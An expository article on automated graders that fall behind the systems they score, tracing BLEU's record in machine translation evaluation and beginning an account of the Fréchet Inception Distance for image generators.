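# Weaker models grading stronger ones across the history of AI evaluation

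## What it means for a grader to be weaker than the system it grades

GenEval is a benchmark for programs that generate images from text. It has several hundred short prompts and automatically checks each image against its prompt, mainly with an object detector, a network that finds and names the things in a picture. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows two of the detector's results for the prompt "a dining table". The detector passed an image from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a generator from 2022. For an image in a different style from Bagel, a far more capable generator from 2025, the same detector reported no dining table. It had been trained on COCO, a collection of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them.

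A grader, here, is any automated procedure that scores a system's output, from a word-matching formula to a language model. Researchers rely on graders because human judgement is slow and expensive. A team tuning a translation system may need to compare hundreds of variants, and Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, call the human effort for that prohibitive. They add that an objective, reproducible score lets readers compare results across papers. Scores stay comparable only if nobody alters the grader, so most benchmarks keep its formula or weights (the numbers a network learns in training) as they were at publication, while the systems it scores go on improving.

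### Kinds of grader

The oldest widely used graders measure overlap with a reference, which is a translation, caption or answer that a person wrote. BLEU, from 2002, scores a machine translation by the short runs of words it shares with a human one. Question answering has cruder graders, such as the "contains" rule, which counts an answer as right if a reference answer appears anywhere in it.

The next graders measured distance in a trained network's feature space. The network turns each text or image into a long list of numbers, and items that are alike in ways the network has learned get similar lists. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) places BERTScore, which compares two texts this way, between the overlap formulas and the language models. For images, the Fréchet Inception Distance compares a collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones.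 CLIPScore compares a picture with its caption, so it needs no reference.

Object detectors allowed a more itemised check of whether an image matched its prompt. *GenEval* (2023) checks for each object in the prompt, counts how many appear, classifies their colours, and uses the positions of two bounding boxes to determine whether one object is left of another.

A judge is a grader that is itself a language model, or a vision-language model when the outputs are images. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes the ordinary case as ŷ = J(x, C), where the judge J takes an output x and some context C and returns a verdict ŷ. If C includes a reference answer, the judge only has to determine whether the two answers are equivalent; otherwise, it must work out from its own knowledge what a good answer would be.

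Judging without a reference became common because many questions have no single answer to compare with. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used open-ended questions, for which measuring overlap with a reference is useless and writing a rule-based checker is extremely hard. Its judges either pick the better of two answers (or declare a tie) or score a single answer. But the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores can miss subtle differences and are likely to shift if the judge model is replaced, which is one more reason to keep an old judge.

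### Three senses of "weaker"

A grader may be unable to do the task at all. For example, BLEU cannot translate a sentence, and an object detector cannot draw a table. This is no objection by itself, because a tool can measure how well a task was done without being able to do it.

A weaker grader may be able to do the task, but less accurately than the system it grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) covers this situation, which is usual when a new model is better than the judge in at least some ways. Its proof shows that a judge no more accurate than the graded model can save at most half of the human labels an evaluation would otherwise need. The danger is clearest when the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. For example, a judge might answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, while system A gets those 80 and 5 more right, and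 system B gets those 80 and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, right answers are marked wrong and wrong answers are marked right. System A therefore scores 95 instead of 85, and system B scores 85 instead of 95.

Dorner and colleagues prove that on two-option questions, a judge's labels completely reverse the ranking of the systems it grades if every system is right wherever the judge is right. When they had Llama-3 70B, which scores 79% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, supply the labels for ten leading models, the ranking was badly out of order but not reversed. A simple script with the correct answer key could have graded the same models perfectly. Being worse at the task therefore harms grading to the extent that the grader has to do the task itself.

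In the remaining and most important sense, a grader is too weak if it doesn't check answers accurately enough to distinguish the systems being compared. People mostly use a benchmark to learn which of two systems is better, or whether a change helped. Whether a grader is good enough depends on whether it gets this right, regardless of its other capabilities. The same grader, making the same errors, can be adequate for comparing one pair of systems and useless for another.

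### Checking and producing

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) says that stronger judges are needed as models' responses grow more sophisticated. Whether this is true depends on the task. Checking a completed sudoku means looking for repeats in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. This is no harder for a difficult puzzle than for an easy one, so the same grader works however good the solver is. Similarly, a program can confirm that each step of a proof in a formal language follows by the rules, even if the proof took mathematicians decades to find.

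There is no such shortcut for grading essays and translations. A checker has to catch an irony to notice that a translator missed it, which takes about the same command of both languages as translating well. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, remark that evaluating free text is often just as challenging as generating it. A reference answer helps less when there are more right answers. It is enough for grading a question about the capital of Peru, but a sentence may have fifty good translations, and a strong translation system may well produce one that doesn't resemble the reference.

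There is some evidence that checking is easier than generating, even for open-ended reasoning. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluation needs significantly less "semantic capacity" than generation. The researchers prompted small models, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to score worked solutions to mathematics and science problems for qualities such as logicality and factuality, and the models judged poorly. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, and these predicted the scores of a much larger judge, DeepSeek-V3, far better than the prompted models did. But DeepSeek-V3's scores served as both the training labels and the standard of correctness, so the experiment shows that a small model can learn to reproduce a strong judge's scores. It does not show whether those scores were right, or what the small model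 could do with no stronger judge to learn from.

Checking takes more than one skill. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared small language models at marking answers right or wrong and at scoring the quality of open-ended answers. Phi-4 was the best at marking answers right or wrong but came ninth at scoring quality. A judge's record on one kind of checking is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

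### Meta-evaluation

Researchers test a grader by comparing its scores with human labels, meaning people's verdicts on the same outputs. This is called meta-evaluation. Researchers can measure how often the grader and people agree on single outputs, or they can average each system's scores and check whether the grader ranks the systems in the same order as people do. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has long run both tests, which it calls "segment level" and "system level". Ma and colleagues report its 2019 results.

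A grader can judge single outputs poorly and still rank systems well, because errors that affect all systems equally don't change their order. Thakur and colleagues had nine language models answer 400 trivia questions and compared various graders with human markers. One grader, the "contains" rule, marked an answer correct if it contained a reference answer. Its chance-corrected agreement with human markers was 64 (Scott's pi, where 100 is perfect), while human markers reached about 96 against their own majority vote. The rule's marks were too low, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

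*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found a wider spread among newer judges. Five of them compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 pairings that people had also voted on. Agreement on single verdicts was poor. The median kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.217, where 1 is perfect. For rankings, the study used Kendall's tau, which is the number of system pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total, here 36. Two judges reached 0.889, or 34 pairs in the right order. One reached 0.167, or 21 pairs, while random ordering would get about 18.

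In the opposite failure, a grader agrees with people on most single outputs but scores systems badly because its errors are concentrated on particular systems. Thakur and colleagues found judges that matched people on more than 90% of answers but still misstated some model's overall score by more than 10 points. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) shows that such errors can also change how systems rank. The study compared "oracle" rankers, which draw on the human relevance labels themselves, with search systems that use language models to rank documents. People placed certain oracle rankers above all the systems based on language models, but the language-model judges placed those same oracles below all of them.

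Correlation across systems is also easy to overrate, because one very bad system that any grader can spot may produce a high figure by itself. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined WMT's 2019 data and found that YiSi-2, a grader that compares a translation with the source text, correlated with human scores at 0.92 across 22 English–German systems. Without two outlier systems, the correlation was −0.01. Among a handful of systems of nearly equal quality, correlation varies by chance, and Mathur and colleagues warn against reading every low figure for the top few systems as a defect of the grader. Ma and colleagues note that people also struggle to rank such systems.

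### Overtaking, lag and saturation

Suppose a grader misstates every system's score by 5 points, upwards for some systems and downwards for others. Two systems with true scores of 50 and 70 would, at worst, be graded 55 and 65, which halves the gap but keeps the order. Two systems with true scores of 70 and 72 could be graded 75 and 67, which reverses the order. The grader's error is the same size in both cases, but its ranking of the second pair is unreliable.

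If the grader marks every system down by the same 5 points, the error cancels and even the 2-point gap survives. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that a judge that behaves the same way towards all systems can recover their order if it only marks answers right or wrong, but may not if it uses three or more score levels. Suppose a judge marks from 1 to 3 and is accurate except that it always gives a 3 to answers that deserve a 2. A system whose answers all deserve a 2 then averages 3. A better system, with 40% of its answers worth 1 and 60% worth 3, gets its true average of 2.2 and ranks lower.

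Dorner and colleagues give the general rule for right-or-wrong marking. If a grader agrees with the truth on a share *r* of a system's outputs, its score for that system can be off by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. Without further assumptions, one can trust its ranking of two systems only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). Agreement of 95% therefore guarantees the order only for gaps above 10 points. Leading models often differ by 1 or 2 points, and guaranteeing their order requires agreement above 99%. This is a worst case, and real errors often partly cancel, but nobody can know that they do without collecting human labels on those systems.

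A grader has been overtaken when its errors are as large as the differences between the systems it must tell apart. This can happen because the systems draw closer together while the errors stay the same, as in the example of 70 and 72, or because the errors grow, as they did for the dining table. Kamath and colleagues call this growing disagreement between a fixed grader and human labels, as the outputs change, benchmark drift.

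Saturation is a separate condition in which the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. It can happen even with a flawless grader if the questions are too easy. When the grader is also weaker than the systems it grades, it may hide the saturation by wrongly failing good outputs, which leaves apparent room for improvement where there is none. Kamath and colleagues found this on GenEval.

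Four dates mark the career of a fixed grader:

- Entry into service is the year its designers published it, or the year a benchmark adopted it.
- First evidence of failure is the earliest published comparison with human labels in which the grader misjudges systems that were current at the time, by enough to affect how they compare.
- General recognition comes when the people who run the field's competitions and benchmarks, or most of those who publish on them, treat the failure as established.
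- Replacement comes when new papers rely mainly on a different grader. It may never come, or may be only partial.

The lag is the time between when a system overtakes a grader and when the field notices this or replaces the grader. The end of the lag is fairly easy to date from publications. The start usually goes unrecorded, so researchers have to reconstruct it later by collecting human labels on the outputs of both older and newer systems. Where nobody has done this, the first evidence of failure has to serve as the start date, and the estimated lag is probably too short.

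## BLEU: word overlap as the measure of machine translation

For more than twenty years, machine translation researchers have graded their systems mainly with BLEU, the word-matching formula from *Bleu* (2002), by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues. The formula has hardly changed since then, but the kind of system it grades has changed twice. Rule-based programs, which used grammars and dictionaries written by hand, gave way to statistical systems, which built sentences from phrases found in translated documents. Neural networks then replaced the statistical systems.

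### How BLEU computes a score

An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, BLEU's precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. For example, if the output is the word "the" seven times and the reference contains "the" twice, p₁ is 2/7, whereas it would be 7/7 without clipping.

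The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Precision alone would reward a system for translating only the parts it was likely to translate correctly, so the brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, BP is 1 when *c* is greater than *r*, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100.

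Suppose the reference is "the committee rejected the proposal on Friday". Three possible outputs score as follows:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee accepted the proposal on Friday | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1 | 49 |
| the proposal on Friday | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.47 | 47 |
| on Friday the panel turned down the plan | 4/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 1 | 0 |

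The output with the highest score reverses the meaning of the reference. It differs from the reference in one word, and BLEU gives that word no more weight than "the" or "on". Changing "accepted" to "refused" would make the translation correct but leave the score at 49, because neither word is in the reference. The fragment "the proposal on Friday" scores almost as high. The only complete and correct translation of the three scores zero, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

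Researchers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set, often of one or two thousand sentences. They add up the matches and the totals across all the sentences before dividing. A test set containing just the reversed sentence and the paraphrase would have precisions of 10/15, 5/13, 2/11 and 1/9, and a score of 27. For single sentences, researchers use smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive ones. Neither practice gives the paraphrase more credit than the reversed sentence.

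More references help only somewhat. BLEU's designers meant it for several references per sentence, but Mathur and colleagues note that researchers in recent years have used just one. Adding "on Friday the panel rejected the plan" as a second reference would raise the paraphrase's score from 0 to 41, but the reversed sentence would still score 49.

Word overlap is a reasonable guide to quality as long as most mismatches are mistakes. A poor system loses matches because it drops words or scrambles their order. A system that seldom makes such mistakes loses matches mainly by choosing different words from the reference, so its score depends heavily on how closely its word choices resemble those of one human translator. This is a reason to expect BLEU to fail as translation improves, but evidence is needed to show whether and when it did.

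### Misranked systems, 2003 to 2006

The case for trusting BLEU was that its scores matched human judgments. Papineni and colleagues found that it ranked five sets of Chinese–English translations much as human judges did, and that it distinguished human translations from machine ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeated the check in its yearly evaluations of Arabic–English and Chinese–English systems. A large study by Deborah Coughlin in 2003 found one case where BLEU and human judges disagreed, and early signs that statistical systems scored higher than other kinds.

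BLEU failed much more clearly in NIST's 2005 evaluation, which Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn analyzed in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). Two judges had rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the reference's meaning the output kept. Of the seven Arabic–English entries, the one that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Across all seven, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy scores (R² = 0.14) and 0.2% of the variation in fluency scores. Without the misranked entry, it accounted for 87% for adequacy and 74% for fluency.

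The other six entries were phrase-based statistical systems trained on the same translated text, and most were tuned to raise BLEU. For the misranked entry, English speakers chose among machine translations of each Arabic phrase and then edited the result. In one sentence, where the reference had an Iranian official who "would boycott" a conference and a king who accused Iran of "meddling", this entry had "will not attend" and "interfering". The judges gave it 5 and 4 for adequacy. The system ranked second by BLEU left out the boycott, and the judges gave it 3 and 2. The two translations still had similar numbers of matches, with 24 single words and 12 four-word runs for the edited translation and 27 and 10 for the second-ranked system's.

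Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a second test with only fully automatic systems, because one could object that a grader of machine translation need not cope with human editing. They compared Systran, a commercial rule-based program, with two statistical systems that translated from French. They trained one on the full text of 14 to 15 million words and the other on 1/64 of it, an amount they chose so that its BLEU score would be slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and by their ratings BLEU had scored Systran far too low.

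The same researchers also calculated how many garbled versions of a translation would get about the same BLEU score. If a translation is cut wherever two neighbouring words don't match the reference, the pieces can be shuffled without losing any matches. An output of *k* words with *b* matching pairs therefore has at least (*k* − *b*)! rearrangements that score about the same. One 18-word sentence with 10 matching pairs has 8!, or 40,320. Some sentences from a leading 2005 system had more than 10⁷³. Unmatched words can also be replaced, so "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken" without lowering the score.

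BLEU's tolerance for reordered words matters less as systems improve. As Callison-Burch and colleagues point out, the closer an output is to the reference, the fewer ways there are to shuffle it without lowering its score, and no real system shuffles its sentences to exploit BLEU anyway. BLEU's failure to credit synonyms and paraphrases is a bigger problem for a system that translates well but words its output differently from the reference.

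The 2006 results showed that BLEU could fail when comparing different kinds of system. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that it might be valid only for comparing sufficiently similar systems, and its later record fits this. Mathur and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Ehud Reiter, in which BLEU's correlation with human scores for English and German changed from year to year between 2006 and 2016. The correlation was low for most of 2006 to 2012, possibly because strong rule-based systems were still competing. By 2016 few teams entered rule-based systems, and statistical systems mostly beat them. Over the next three years most systems were neural, and most automatic graders' scores for these correlated highly with human scores. BLEU had become more reliable without being improved, because teams had largely stopped entering the systems it scored inaccurately.

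### The best systems of 2019

That recovery looked less secure once the organisers of WMT, the annual translation conference, examined the strongest systems separately. In 2019, Ma and colleagues computed BLEU's correlation with human scores for all 22 English–German systems, then for progressively smaller groups of the best. The correlation was 0.969 for all 22, below 0.5 for the top ten, and negative for the top six and the top four, which means that within those two groups the systems people preferred tended to have lower BLEU scores.

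The correlation fell towards zero or below it in seven of the 18 language pairs. Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human ratings were sound, BLEU was "no longer a reliable metric for judging our best systems". Most of the newer graders entered that year declined in the same way, so the problem was not limited to word overlap. BERTr, which matches words by their representations in a language network, declined less than the others. BLEU kept its correlation for English–Czech and English–Russian, however, and correlations for English–Chinese rose as the weaker systems were excluded.

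Mathur and colleagues re-examined these results in 2020 to test whether a few very bad systems had inflated the published correlations. They needed a way to identify outliers that the outliers themselves would not distort, so they measured each system's distance from the median human score, divided it by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and dropped any system for which the result was above 2.5. For English–German this removed two systems, and BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. For English–Kazakh it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. It hardly changed for Lithuanian–English, and for Gujarati–English it rose from 0.83 to 0.97 because BLEU had overrated the bad system there.

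Outliers also hid differences between graders. With all 22 English–German systems included, BLEU looked nearly as good as YiSi-1 and ESIM, two neural-network graders. Without the two outliers, YiSi-1 and ESIM reached correlations of 0.92 and 0.93, compared with 0.81 for BLEU.

Mathur and colleagues doubted the other claim, that graders become less reliable as systems improve. Shrinking the group from 22 systems to four changes its size as well as its quality, so they kept the size fixed and moved a window of four or eight systems up the ranking from worst to best. For German–English, BLEU scores had a correlation of +1 with human judgements for the systems ranked second to fifth. When the window moved up one place, to the top four, the correlation fell to −1. They found no consistent trend across language pairs.

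The results for individual language pairs also fitted the claim poorly. In four pairs the best systems were close to human quality, so if BLEU were weak at judging strong systems, its correlation among the top systems should have fallen in all four. It fell in two, stayed level in one and rose in one. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to settle the matter. They had shown that BLEU's high correlations were weak evidence of its ability to separate good systems from one another, but not whether that ability was getting worse.

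### "Stop Using BLEU"

By 2022 the WMT organisers were sure enough about BLEU to put the advice "Stop Using BLEU" in the subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022). Their evidence came from better human labels than those of 2019. Professional translators, or trained raters for Russian, marked each error in an output and classed it by severity. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a sentence too garbled to analyse.

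The organisers compared 20 graders in 201 settings that varied by language pair, kind of text and way of measuring agreement. BLEU came 19th overall, and last of the 13 graders that use a reference. The top graders were learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict how a person would rate a new translation. COMET, one of the best known, reads the source text, the output and the reference together.

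The organisers also checked the graders against a separate set of ratings by bilingual raters, which covered 564 pairs of systems in 13 language directions. BLEU gave the higher score to the system that people preferred in 70.7% of pairs. The best learned metric, MetricX XXL, did so in 86.2%.

A third set of human ratings gave nearly the opposite result. For six translation directions into English, crowd workers had scored outputs by comparing them with a reference translation, without seeing the source text. Measured against these ratings, a variant of BLEU ranked first, BLEU itself fourth with 65.3%, and MetricX XXL eleventh with 62.0%. Freitag and colleagues concluded that such raters, much like BLEU, compare surface wording without much attention to meaning.

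The organisers had independent grounds for discarding the human labels that favour BLEU, although doing so could look circular, particularly as some organisers had entered their own metrics. Earlier work had found that ratings of this type placed human translations below machine ones, whereas professional translators who marked errors placed human translations higher. The crowd ratings also appeared to be of poor quality, since 63% had failed the controls and already been thrown out. The finding also slightly strengthens the 2019 result, because in at least four of the seven language pairs where BLEU faltered that year, raters had worked from a reference, which should have helped BLEU if it had any effect.

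### Six years of Google Translate

In *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*, Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024) overcame the shortage of systems that had stopped Mathur and colleagues by collecting successive versions of Google Translate. They had it translate the same 1,371 sentences, mostly from news, every week from May 2018 to March 2024, in 12 directions among English, German, Italian and Chinese. They kept roughly one version a month and dropped duplicates, which left 56 to 63 versions in each direction.

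They then paired versions less than a year apart, so that large gaps in quality would not make the task too easy, and measured how often each grader scored the newer version higher. Random guessing would pick the newer version half the time.

| Grader | All pairs | Into English | From English | Into German | Into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 73.9% | 66.6% | 71.6% | 76.4% | 72.6% |
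| chrF | 71.4% | 74.5% | 57.8% | 60.4% | 74.6% |
| BLEU | 68.2% | 71.7% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 76.4% |
| BERTScore | 68.0% | 65.4% | 62.2% | 68.8% | 68.6% |

BLEU is modestly less accurate than COMET-22 overall, but its accuracy depends heavily on the languages. It beat COMET-22 on translations into English and Chinese, but did little better than guessing on translations into German. The table also includes chrF, which works like BLEU but counts runs of characters rather than words, so it gives some credit for a different form of the same word.

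All of these results depend on the assumption, which Wu and colleagues state openly, that newer versions are better. They collected no human ratings of their own. They make the assumption because companies commonly test updates on people before releasing them, but they grant that it may not always hold. Where an update made translations worse, the study counts a grader as wrong if it correctly ranked the older version higher.

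To see whether accuracy changed over time, Wu and colleagues moved a window of 36 versions from the earliest to the latest. Every grader they tested became clearly less accurate in at least seven of the 12 directions, though accuracy rose or stayed level in others. This supports the claim that Mathur and colleagues had left open. It doesn't show that the graders' errors grew, because if Google's improvements became smaller, later versions would have been closer in quality and harder to rank even for a grader whose errors stayed the same.

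English–German is more informative because, over the same versions, the learned metrics became more accurate while BLEU and chrF became less accurate. Smaller gaps between versions cannot alone explain this, since the gaps were the same for every grader. More likely, Google's later improvements in translation into German were of a kind that word overlap does not detect. The study also cannot rule out that Google had begun using learned metrics to choose its updates, in which case those metrics would have scored the newer versions higher.

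### Why BLEU stayed

This evidence had little effect on what researchers did. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers that compared translation systems, published at the main computational linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020. Of these, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% used it without any other grader or human evaluation. That second share rose to 82.1% for 2019 and 2020. In 2018, twelve years after Callison-Burch and colleagues published their critique, NAACL, one of those conferences, gave the original BLEU paper a Test-of-Time award.

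Marie and colleagues counted 108 new metrics proposed as alternatives to BLEU during the decade. Outside the papers that introduced them, 89% appeared in no translation paper at these conferences, and only two, chrF and RIBES, appeared in more than two papers.

Relying on BLEU could lead to wrong conclusions. In WMT's 2020 Japanese–English competition, a system called NiuTrans led by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant margin that most papers would present as proof of a better system. But another system, Tohoku-AIP-NTT, came first both in human evaluation and by chrF. In the Chinese–English competition, the system that came first in human evaluation and by chrF trailed the BLEU leader by 0.3 points.

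BLEU has become somewhat less common since. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), a survey of 14,171 papers from 2020 to 2025, finds it in 87.4% of those on machine translation. The survey calls the continued use of old general-purpose graders without empirical justification "metric inertia". Its figures are less exact than those of Marie and colleagues. Three language models extracted the details from each paper and a fourth checked them, but the result matched human annotators on whether a paper used automatic metrics in only about 75% of a 110-paper sample. That question is harder than it sounds, since two human annotators agreed with each other on it 80% of the time. The 87.4% also includes papers that report BLEU alongside a better grader, such as COMET, which has become a major one in the field. Researchers who report both have not been misled by BLEU in the way that those who report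 BLEU alone may have been.

Several explanations of BLEU's persistence are in circulation, and the record allows some of them to be tested.

The most obvious reason is cost, which explains why researchers use an automatic grader instead of paying human judges, but not why they choose BLEU. *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026) surveyed 24,291 papers on text generation and found that only about 30% of recent translation papers report any human evaluation. Another automatic metric, chrF, costs just as little as BLEU, runs in the same standard software and was more accurate both at WMT22 (76.2% of pairs against 70.7%) and on Google Translate. Cost is a better reason for avoiding learned metrics, which require running a large neural network.

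Language coverage is a related reason. In *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025) point out that learned metrics have advanced mainly on the hundred or so languages with the most data. Almost 7,000 others lack enough text even to train a translation system. Overlap metrics need only a reference translation, so they may be the only automatic option for these languages. But this again favours chrF as much as BLEU, and most of the published comparisons above concern languages with plenty of data.

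Comparability with old scores would favour BLEU, because an author who reports it can compare a new system with ten years of published results without running any of the old systems. Marie and colleagues found that nearly 40% of papers in 2019 and 2020 copied scores from earlier work in this way. These comparisons were often unsound, because BLEU depends on how the software splits text into words and treats capitals and punctuation. Common variants of this processing moved the score of one unchanged set of Japanese–English translations from 25.5 to 27.8, a difference twice NiuTrans's winning margin.

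SacreBLEU, a tool introduced in 2018, removes this problem by standardising the processing, but many papers that copied scores in 2020 still did not use it. The timing also fits the explanation poorly, because authors rarely copied scores before 2015, when BLEU was just as common in papers. Comparability may have helped BLEU survive later, but something else sustained it before then.

Familiarity with BLEU fits the timing better. Marie and colleagues observe that most papers call a difference in BLEU "small", "large" or "significant" as if everyone knew what a point meant. A reader who has never used chrF can't tell whether a gain of 0.01 matters. But readers understand a BLEU point less well than they think. When Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence of the Japanese–English output with a single word repeated 10,000 times, the score of the whole test set fell by 6.8 points. A significance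 test correctly found no reliable difference between the two versions, but the use of such tests had declined sharply since 2016.

There is also some direct evidence of pressure from reviewers. In a published collection of reviews from a 2017 conference, one reviewer was suspicious of authors who presented "only METEOR results and no BLEU". METEOR is a rival metric that gives credit for synonyms. Marie and colleagues mention that reviewers may even ask authors to remove other metrics. These few examples cannot show how common such requests were, but they fit a wider pattern in which even authors who collect human judgements now almost always add automatic scores. According to Schmidtová and colleagues, 10–22% of text-generation papers before 2000 relied on human evaluation alone, and only 2–3% did between 2020 and 2025.

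Of these explanations, familiarity and reviewers' expectations best explain why researchers chose BLEU over chrF, which was more accurate and just as easy to compute. Both depend on what everyone else is using. An author who reported only chrF would have had to explain the scores to readers and defend the absence of BLEU to reviewers, and would have gained little personally from the better measurement. These pressures are enough to keep a grader in use even when most of its users know its faults.

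### The defence of BLEU

BLEU can also be a sound choice. Callison-Burch and colleagues, who were early critics of it, still approved of using it to track broad changes to a single system, to compare systems that work in similar ways, and to tune a system's settings until a better metric came along. They advised against using it to compare systems built on very different principles or to look for improvements that word overlap captures poorly. Marie and colleagues call BLEU valid when researchers use it properly, but they recommend better metrics.

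The record supports this defence when the systems are of a similar kind and differ widely in quality. BLEU tracked human adequacy scores well across the six statistical systems of 2005. In 2019, with outliers removed, its correlation with human ratings was still 0.94 for English–Finnish and 0.97 for Lithuanian–English. Very bad systems tend to get low BLEU scores, which is how they inflated the correlations. A team can use BLEU to check in seconds whether a change has broken its system.

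Similarity between systems is harder to judge than it was in 2006, when rule-based and statistical systems were clearly different. Two neural systems may share a design and still differ in how freely they reword a sentence. Ma and colleagues expected the unsupervised systems in their 2019 data, which had learned with almost no translated text, to be "more creative" and stray further from the references. BLEU would penalise such a system for its wording even if its translations were just as good, and a reader could not tell the reason from the score.

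Cavalin and colleagues propose a fix that keeps BLEU's formula. BLEU pools its counts over the test set, so long sentences weigh more than short ones. They instead compute a smoothed score for each sentence and average the results, which gives every sentence equal weight. In their tests on WMT's 2023 data, this brought BLEU considerably closer to human judgement. The method requires nothing extra, yet only one of the 345 papers they inspected had used it for BLEU. But it doesn't change how BLEU scores each sentence, so the translation that reverses the decision about the proposal would still score higher than the correct paraphrase.

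The weak point of the defence is how large a difference in BLEU must be before it can be trusted. Mathur and colleagues examined pairs of systems from 2019 and concluded that, even for the leading metrics, a threshold high enough to screen out false improvements would require unrealistically large gains, while a lower one would let many false improvements through. NiuTrans's lead of 1.1 points in 2020 was too small to trust. Comparing similar systems did not guarantee a correct ranking either. The Google Translate data consist entirely of successive versions of one service, which is close to the use that Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended, yet BLEU scored the newer version higher only 56.3% of the time on translations into German.

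## Fréchet Inception Distance: an image classifier from 2015 scoring image generators

BLEU compares each output with a human translation. A program that generates photographs of faces has no such reference, since no particular face is the right answer. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) therefore compared a collection of 50,000 generated images with a collection of real ones. Their score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), was a by-product of work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. FID soon became the main score for image generators of every kind. It does not measure whether an image matches its prompt; graders such as CLIPScore do that.

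### How the score works

Each image passes through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of a collection called ImageNet. Just before it picks a class, the network represents the image as 2,048 numbers, its features. Researchers summarise the features of each collection by their mean and their covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. They then treat each collection as a Gaussian, a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, and compute the distance between the two:

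FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

Here μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance for the real images, μ₂ and Σ₂ are those for the generated ones, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better.

With only one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose that the real images' values for this feature follow a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Three generators might score as follows:

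| Generated values | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bell curve slightly too low and too narrow | 4 | 1.5 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| The right average with little variety | 5 | 0.5 | 0 + 2.25 = 2.25 |
| Always 3 or 7, half the time each | 5 | 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The second generator scores worst because the formula penalises lost variety. This was useful in 2017, when GANs often produced a few kinds of picture over and over. The third gets a perfect score, although it never produces the most common real value, because the formula compares only the mean and standard deviation.

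Heusel and colleagues used only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons", and chose the Gaussian because it assumes the least beyond those two. They tested FID by adding noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to pictures of celebrities, and by mixing in ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as the damage increased, while the older Inception Score, which doesn't use real images for comparison, sometimes failed to reflect it. The generators of the time also differed widely. For example, the new training method lowered one GAN's FID on the celebrity faces from 21.4 to 12.5.

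### What Inception-v3 had reason to notice

The standard copy of the network is a file dated 5 December 2015. It was trained to detect features that separate one ImageNet class from another, such as the coats of two dog breeds. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so training did not reward the network for detecting whether a person's eyes match.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) traced which parts of an image affect the score. The researchers computed the statistics of 49,999 generated faces, added one more, and mapped which regions of the added image changed FID most. These regions were mostly outside the face, on things the network classified as ImageNet objects, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap. In images of cats, which have several ImageNet classes, the most important regions were mostly on the cat.

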